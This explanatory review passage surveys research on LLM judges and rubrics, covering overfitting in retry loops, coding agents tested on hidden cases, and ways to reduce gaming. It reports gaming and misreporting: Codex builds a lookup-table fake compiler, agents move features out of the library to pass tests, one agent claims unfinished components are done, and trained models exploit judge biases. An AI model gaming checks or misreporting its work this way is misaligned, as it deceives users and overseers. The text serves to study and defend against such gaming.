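The amount of shared history also mattered. Pan and colleagues gave the author and the judge either one or three earlier rounds each. When both had the same number, the gap was clear, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When they had different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even though one of them had more history than in the setting with one round each. Each setting had only 23 essays per model, so the study could have missed a smaller gap.

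A judge can also rate a draft lower when its prompt includes a low score for an earlier version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the researchers told the models that the text was a revision and gave a randomly chosen previous score below the pass mark. This lowered the average rating for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a follow-up test, warning the models to disregard the added information didn't reduce the effect. The simplest protection is to show the judge only the current draft.

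### Retests with newer models

Newer experiments with judges that have no memory found less overfitting. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a model revised 40 texts over six rounds using a judge's feedback. Fresh ratings at the end were 0.30 standard deviations higher than at the start (interval 0.10 to 0.53), and rerating the texts revealed no inflation from lucky scores. Judges from another model family rated texts revised with the feedback only 0.06 standard deviations higher than texts revised with a generic request, a difference that could be due to chance. The model therefore doesn't seem to have exploited one judge, but the judge's comments may not have helped much either. The test could have missed judge-specific gains smaller than about 0.26 standard deviations.

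Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, had an agent revise 30 machine learning papers for five rounds, running new experiments where necessary. The score from the reviewer that guided the revisions rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. A held-out reviewer's score rose from 5.50 to 6.15, a little over half as much. The rest of the gain may be overfitting, or the two reviewers may use the scale differently. Taking the best of several revisions also inflates both figures. The agent resolved 128 of 150 complaints about matters such as experiments and presentation but only 2 of 18 about novelty or significance, so it did more than persuade the reviewer.

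Neither experiment used human raters, and a held-out model may share the first judge's mistakes. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small models on their own verdicts about answers to school mathematics problems. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while the true accuracy stayed at 20%. When Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, they still accepted 55% of the errors the training had produced. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) avoids this problem by using a program instead of a second model to score revisions made in response to a judge.

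When no program can score the work, researchers can restrict revisions to changes that shouldn't matter much. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran 984 research papers through ten rounds of review and editing, using Qwen3.6-35B for both.

| What the editor could do | Papers scoring higher | Papers scoring lower |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the model rated the same paper again) | 27% | 28% |
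| Make only cosmetic changes | 36% | 22% |
| Make any change, including inventing evidence | 36% | 28% |

Cosmetic edits raised scores only slightly, and more than half of the papers changed score without any edits. Allowing the editor to invent evidence did not raise scores further, possibly because it rarely did so. Clearer writing might also deserve a slightly better score, and neither people nor other models checked the edited papers. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that automatic rewriting raises AI review scores for about $0.25 a paper, but Hatzel and colleagues found no significant effect with a prompt based on that study's.

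### Coding agents that pass only the tests they can run

In programming, hidden tests can serve as the held-out judge. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 30 programs, ranging from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests, which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, as the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had a pass rate 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Gaps tended to be larger for bigger programs and weaker models, and more rounds of revision didn't reliably close them.

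In one run, OpenAI's Codex wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a fake compiler that looked up the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search software selected the fake because its visible score was higher. Such exploits were rare. More often, a program's features worked separately but not together. For example, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

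Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points.

These gaps overstate the effect of retrying against tests. Combining features is harder than building them one by one, so an agent that had never run the visible tests would probably show a gap too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't in itself evidence of reward hacking. *AgentSWE* (2026), in which coding agents build and improve other agents, reduces this problem by drawing its visible and hidden cases from the same pool. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones.

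*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compares agents with and without access to the tests, which SpecBench does not do. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each tried nine times to rebuild a data table as a library, a set of components that other programs can reuse. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 tests and see each test's name and whether it passed. The tests needed a demonstration program to run on, so an agent could pass them by putting features such as sorting in that program instead of the library.

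| Agent | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the demonstration bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, without the tests | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT, without the tests | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude, with the tests | 222 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT, with the tests | 221–222 | 5 of 5 |

The table omits one run in which GPT had the tests but never ran them. It built a genuine library that passed 161.

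Without the tests, both agents delivered real but unfinished libraries. With the tests, they finished the behaviour the tests covered, but in seven of eleven runs they left at least part of it out of working library code. One GPT run contained no library at all, although the agent reported that it had finished the components. A correct library would have passed all 222 tests, but the tests didn't check whether the features were in the library, which the task explicitly required. When the prompt called the tests a development aid and not the goal, Claude built a working library in all three runs, while GPT still bypassed its library in both runs where it used the tests.

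### The same judge as scorer and as coach

The most direct comparison of scores and text comes from a training study, so its results may not carry over to retry loops. Ye and colleagues used the same judge model, with the same rubrics, in two roles. In the first, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning trained the answering model to score higher. In the second, the judge read the answer and wrote general advice for similar tasks, and the answering model learned to respond as a copy of itself would after reading that advice.

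Researchers trained two small models on 7,500 real user requests, with either the model itself or GPT-4o as the judge. Scores produced a larger improvement than advice on a sample of 1,000 training requests, but advice usually produced the larger improvement on new requests. The table shows how many points better the models did with advice than with scores.

| Model and judge | New requests | AlpacaEval | WildBench | ArenaHard | Creative writing |
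|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, judging itself | +0.8 | +2.7 | +3.4 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, judged by GPT-4o | +0.3 | −0.8 | +2.8 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| OLMo-3-7B, judging itself | +1.1 | +4.9 | +5.4 | +2.9 | 0.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B, judged by GPT-4o | +1.4 | +3.8 | +5.9 | +2.6 | +0.2 |

Advice did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons, often by a small margin. If training on scores had overfitted, we would expect a larger gain on the training requests than elsewhere.

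But the two versions differed in more than the form of feedback. Ye and colleagues told the coach to write advice that would apply to other tasks, and that instruction alone discourages fitting to particular requests. The training method also differed. A model trained to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the advice stays closer to its original behaviour than one trained to maximise a score.

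A smaller experiment, with Qwen3-1.7B as the model and Qwen3-4B as the judge, helps to separate these influences. On new requests, the model scored 67.7 after training on scores and 68.6 after training on general advice. It scored 67.9 with the judge's full critique in place of the advice, and 68.1 with only the rubric and no comment on its answer. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from making the feedback general rather than from putting it into words. The new training method wasn't enough on its own either, since the model scored 66.3 when the judge could only pick one of ten stock suggestions.

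GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and evaluated all these results. It was also the training judge in half of the main comparisons. Ye and colleagues report the same trends with a stronger evaluator, but their study mainly tests whether the gains extend to new requests, not whether they would satisfy a different judge. They acknowledge that a biased judge remains a separate problem.

### Whether text is harder to game than numbers

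A written critique gives the software no single number to maximise, so the software can't pick the luckiest of 50 drafts by critique alone. This removes one source of overfitting, but only if nothing else in the loop selects drafts. A loop that runs until the critic has no more objections still selects drafts by a pass/fail verdict.

Agents can also overfit when the software doesn't select among their drafts. In SpecBench, the gap between Claude Code's results on visible and hidden tests was about as large when the software continued from the latest version as when it kept the best one. In Review Arcade, the editor worked from written reviews and the software didn't choose papers by score, but cosmetic edits still raised the ratings.

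Written critiques may even speed up overfitting, because they show the agent what the judge rewards. If the judge of the heating report overrates official-sounding language, the agent can learn this at once from a critique that asks for "a more authoritative tone", but would learn it only slowly from scores. The essay experiment can't show which form is worse, since its author read both scores and comments.

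People who read the critiques can notice when retries overfit to the judge. For example, a council officer who sees the judge ask for an authoritative tone round after round can tell that the report is drifting away from what the council needs.

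## How rubrics are gamed and what reduces it

There are two ways an agent can gain credit on a rubric without improving its work. The judge may pass a criterion that the draft doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. Suppose the school heating report cites a manufacturer's leaflet that mentions heat pump noise, and the judge accepts it as a source that argues against the switch. A better judge would catch this. Now suppose the report recommends heat pumps although its own figures favour gas boilers. Even a perfect judge could pass it on all ten criteria, because none of them requires the recommendation to follow from the costs.

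The best evidence on both problems comes from training, which optimises much harder than a few retries. In the main study below, one training run scored about a million answers (16 for each of 12,519 questions, five times over), while an agent in a retry loop may make only five attempts. But the agent may read the failed criteria directly, whereas a model in training never sees the rubric and has to discover what raises its score. The judge's errors and the rubric's gaps exist before training starts, so they also affect retry loops, though an agent there may learn to exploit them faster or slower than a model in training does.

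### When the judge passes criteria that the work doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades weren't used in training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weaker judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

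To track gaming, they looked every 25 training steps for criteria that the training judge had failed at the previous check and now passed. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN

N is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit, and w is the criterion's weight. If a revised heating report newly passes three equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects the credit for one of them, the rate is 1/3.

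| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise in exploitation under the weaker judge may not be increased gaming, because when a model stops making real progress, mistaken credits make up a larger share of its new credits. But the model's answers did get worse. Its score on HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with doctor-written rubrics, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the stronger judge, the score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Larger models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed almost the same rise in exploitation under the weaker judge.

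Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 mistaken credits into three kinds. The examples in the table apply them to the heating report.

| The judge's error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a criterion with several parts when the work meets only some | 36% | The report gives the installation cost of heat pumps but not of gas boilers |
| Treats something implied as if the work had stated it | 35% | The report sounds favourable to heat pumps but never recommends them |
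| Accepts something related in place of what the criterion requires | 29% | The report discusses school insulation in winter, not how heat pumps perform in the cold |

The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. A developer can therefore expect all three kinds from any judge, and can prevent many of the first kind by splitting criteria that have several parts.

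Another remedy is to make the judge quote its evidence. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a trained model could gain credit by stating that its answers were correct. Scores fell when a judge regraded the answers after being told to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each content criterion it marked as met. In a retry loop, software could also check that each quotation appears in the draft.

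Judge errors can also help an agent pass within a few retries. In a study by Yen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to review a podcast and label each problem with one of three levels of severity. It met this criterion from the fourth attempt on, but by then the judge had also become more lenient about the labels.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger judge didn't solve the problem of omissions. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model before and after it was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge scoring its answers. The panel models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

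When rating answers without the rubric, the panel scored the trained model's about 1.1 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The answers had nearly tripled in length. The rubrics encouraged this because 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and only 9% to errors and other faults it should avoid. Listing the facts in a good answer is much easier than listing all the ways an answer could mislead.

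The judges without the rubric were told to score an answer with a long list of items and several errors below a shorter, accurate one, so they weren't entirely neutral. The result was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. The panel's rating of overall quality fell by 0.2 points there, compared with 1.0 on the other questions.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the harm from training on rubrics comes from adding up the verdicts on individual criteria, which lets an answer make up for missing the crucial point by meeting easy criteria. After Qwen3-4B trained on medical rubrics, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and the training never used fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case, the trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with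 more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, one of which said not to bury the referral in a long text.

Even before training, naming an extra item in an answer without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned credit for a group only by meeting every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none. The study's full method also cancels a group's credit if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care. This method raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. In creative writing, however, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

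A retry loop avoids the problem of easy points if it accepts only drafts that meet every criterion, as in RefineBench and Yen and colleagues' specialist tasks. A loop that stops at a score of 80%, or keeps the highest-scoring draft, doesn't avoid it, and also relies on rubric weights that may be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to requirements that an expert panel considered less essential. Requiring a draft to meet every criterion doesn't help when the rubric omits a requirement.

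### Hiding part of the rubric during training

A shortcut is more useful to a model if the same criteria count every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored answers on a different random subset of each rubric at every training step. All answers to the same question were scored on the same subset, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an independent judge, both graded the model's answers to new questions against the full rubrics.

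With ordinary training, an 8-billion-parameter model's independent rating on medical questions peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's rating kept rising to 72%. The table shows how dropping about half the criteria changed average results late in training. The gap is the training judge's rating minus the independent rating, in percentage points.

| Model size and subject | Independent rating, all criteria | Independent rating, half dropped | Gap, all criteria | Gap, half dropped |
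|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% | 40.3 | 38.4 |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 57.4% | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 26.2% | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| 4B, science | 41.6% | 43.7% | 46.6 | 43.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 16.3% | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 37.8% | 48.1 | 43.9 |

Dropout narrowed the gap in five of the six comparisons, but it was still large in all of them. The models' best independent ratings were about the same with and without dropout, so the method mainly slowed the later decline. A developer who can get regular independent ratings could instead stop training near the peak in those ratings. Each condition had only one training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

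Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% gave slightly worse results on medical questions than dropping none. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy can still reward a shortcut when another is dropped. If three criteria cover the same thing and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. When Yang and colleagues dropped similar criteria together, the independent ratings improved further at every model size.

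Nobody has shown that dropout works in retry loops, and there is reason to doubt it. If the judge reveals a random half of the criteria after each attempt, the agent has a 94% chance of seeing any given criterion within four rounds, and it can remember every one it sees. Until it sees a criterion, it may not know what to fix. Keeping the same criteria hidden throughout the loop would be more useful. The agent could still game the visible criteria, but the developer could use the hidden ones to measure the result.

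### Planting a known bias in the judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a model has learned to exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a single known bias to a judge's score:

biased score = original score + 0.5b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tested four features: a set of particular words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. They tested each one on general instructions and on medical questions. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight cases.

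The model learned to exploit a feature faster when that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Blessings were about as common in good medical answers as in bad ones, and the model was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was less common in good answers to general instructions, and the model didn't exploit it until step 478. This pattern held in all six cases, though six is a small sample.

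Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training. Training raised its score to 47.4 with the original judge and to 44.4 with the judge that rewarded particular words, but lowered it to 36.1 with the judge that rewarded self-praise.

The model could produce most of these features before training. When asked to, it used the favoured words every time, praised itself 95% of the time and followed the format 66% of the time. Much of the delay in training therefore came from finding out what the judge rewarded, which an agent can learn at once from a critique. A few retries could then be enough to exploit a bias that took hundreds of training steps to discover.

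Wang and colleagues also tested ways to detect the problem without knowing the bias. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed it in three of the six cases, while an agent that compared answers from early and late in training found it in all six. A developer can do something similar in a retry loop by comparing the first and last drafts.

### Repairing the rubric before using it

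Developers can also look for gaps before an agent exploits them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present RubricArmor, a system in which one model attacks a rubric and another repairs it:

1. The attacker writes a bad answer that should satisfy every criterion.
2. The rubric's judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that it has a serious fault.
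3. The repairer revises the rubric to catch the fault.
4. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new criteria.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds in a row without an accepted change. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the repairer adds a criterion for the location. For the heating report, an attacker might write a draft whose recommendation contradicts its own costs. The repairer would then add the missing criterion.

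Given pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the attacker described possible faults without writing a bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%. Repair added few criteria, raising the average from 4.4 to 4.7 on one set of tasks. Models trained with the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, though GPT-4.1, not people, judged those results.

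RubricArmor still depends on the separate judge to identify bad answers. The judge might detect that a recommendation contradicts the costs, but it has no way to infer that the council wants to hear from an opponent of heat pumps.

### Whether disclosing the rubric improves the work

Yen and colleagues found that agents repaired about twice as many failed criteria when the critic had the grading rubric. But the grader used the same rubric and no held-out judge rated the answers, so it is unclear whether the agents did better work or only fitted their answers to the grader.

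Feedback may lead to better work because people often know requirements that an agent can't guess. Yen and colleagues designed their feedback to resemble a user explaining what was wrong with an attempt. The criteria for the podcast review included flagging dangerous interview questions and protecting private information, which would make the review more useful regardless of the grader. In the programming tasks whose prompts omitted a function's name, the program needs the right name to work with other code, even though learning it doesn't make the agent a better programmer.

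Other tasks support the view that agents fit their answers to the grader. The women's strength coach refused the man's request in every attempt and failed only because it didn't give his gender as the reason. Adding that reason would have changed a fail to a pass but made little difference to the user. In RefineBench's ecology problem, the disclosed criterion contained the answer. The programming feedback that revealed failed tests included an instruction to fix the general logic and not write code just for those cases, but only tests the agents hadn't seen could confirm that they followed it.

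Disclosing the rubric can raise a model's score even without training. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in an untrained model's prompt, and its average score from the reference panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. When the model couldn't see the rubric, training with the weaker judge never raised the score above 0.38 in either subject. The panel was strict, so judge errors probably explain little of the gain from disclosure. But the panel graded these answers only against the disclosed rubric, so the test doesn't show whether they also became longer or less accurate, as the trained model's answers did.

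*Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) revised answers to satisfy a rubric written by a model, then scored them against a separate rubric written by experts. Of the models it compared, only Opus 5 wrote rubrics that led to a significant gain on the experts' rubric. Satisfying one rubric can therefore improve work by another standard, if the first rubric is good enough.

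Disclosing a rubric criterion to the agent is safest when the user wants exactly what it specifies, such as a required section or data format. It is riskier when the criterion is only a sign of something broader. For example, an agent can cite an opposing source without discussing the issue fairly. Disclosing software tests or exam questions carries the same risk because they only sample the ability they measure.

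A held-out judge could separate the two explanations. For the heating report, a developer could disclose five of the ten criteria to the critic and keep the other five hidden. A second judge, with no rubric and no access to the feedback, would then compare the first and last drafts. The table shows how to interpret the results if scores on the disclosed criteria improve.

| Hidden criteria | Judge without the rubric | Most likely explanation |
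|---|---|---|
| Improve | Prefers the last draft | The work improved beyond the disclosed points |
| Stay the same | Prefers the last draft | The work improved mainly on the disclosed points |
| Stay the same | Has no preference | The agent mainly fitted its wording to the criteria |
| Get worse | Prefers the first draft | The agent gained credit at the expense of other qualities |

The comparison also needs a group of agents that retry without the rubric, since some criteria improve by chance. It should measure changes from the first draft, because the hidden criteria may be harder. A gap between visible and hidden tests, like the one Zhao and colleagues measured, can have causes other than cheating, so *Countdown-Code* has a monitor read the solution and both sets of tests before deciding whether the agent cheated. For written work, people should check some drafts too.

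The second row of the table seems most likely for Yen and colleagues' specialist tasks. Many of the criteria described real requirements, and each agent's best later attempt still met nearly all the criteria its first attempt had met, although other revisions often broke some. In RefineBench, agents that received half of the checklist fixed the faults it covered but still struggled with the rest. The doubled repair rate is therefore good evidence that agents can meet requirements once someone explains them, but not that the answers improved in ways the rubric doesn't cover. Without a held-out judge, we can't rule out that some answers got worse.
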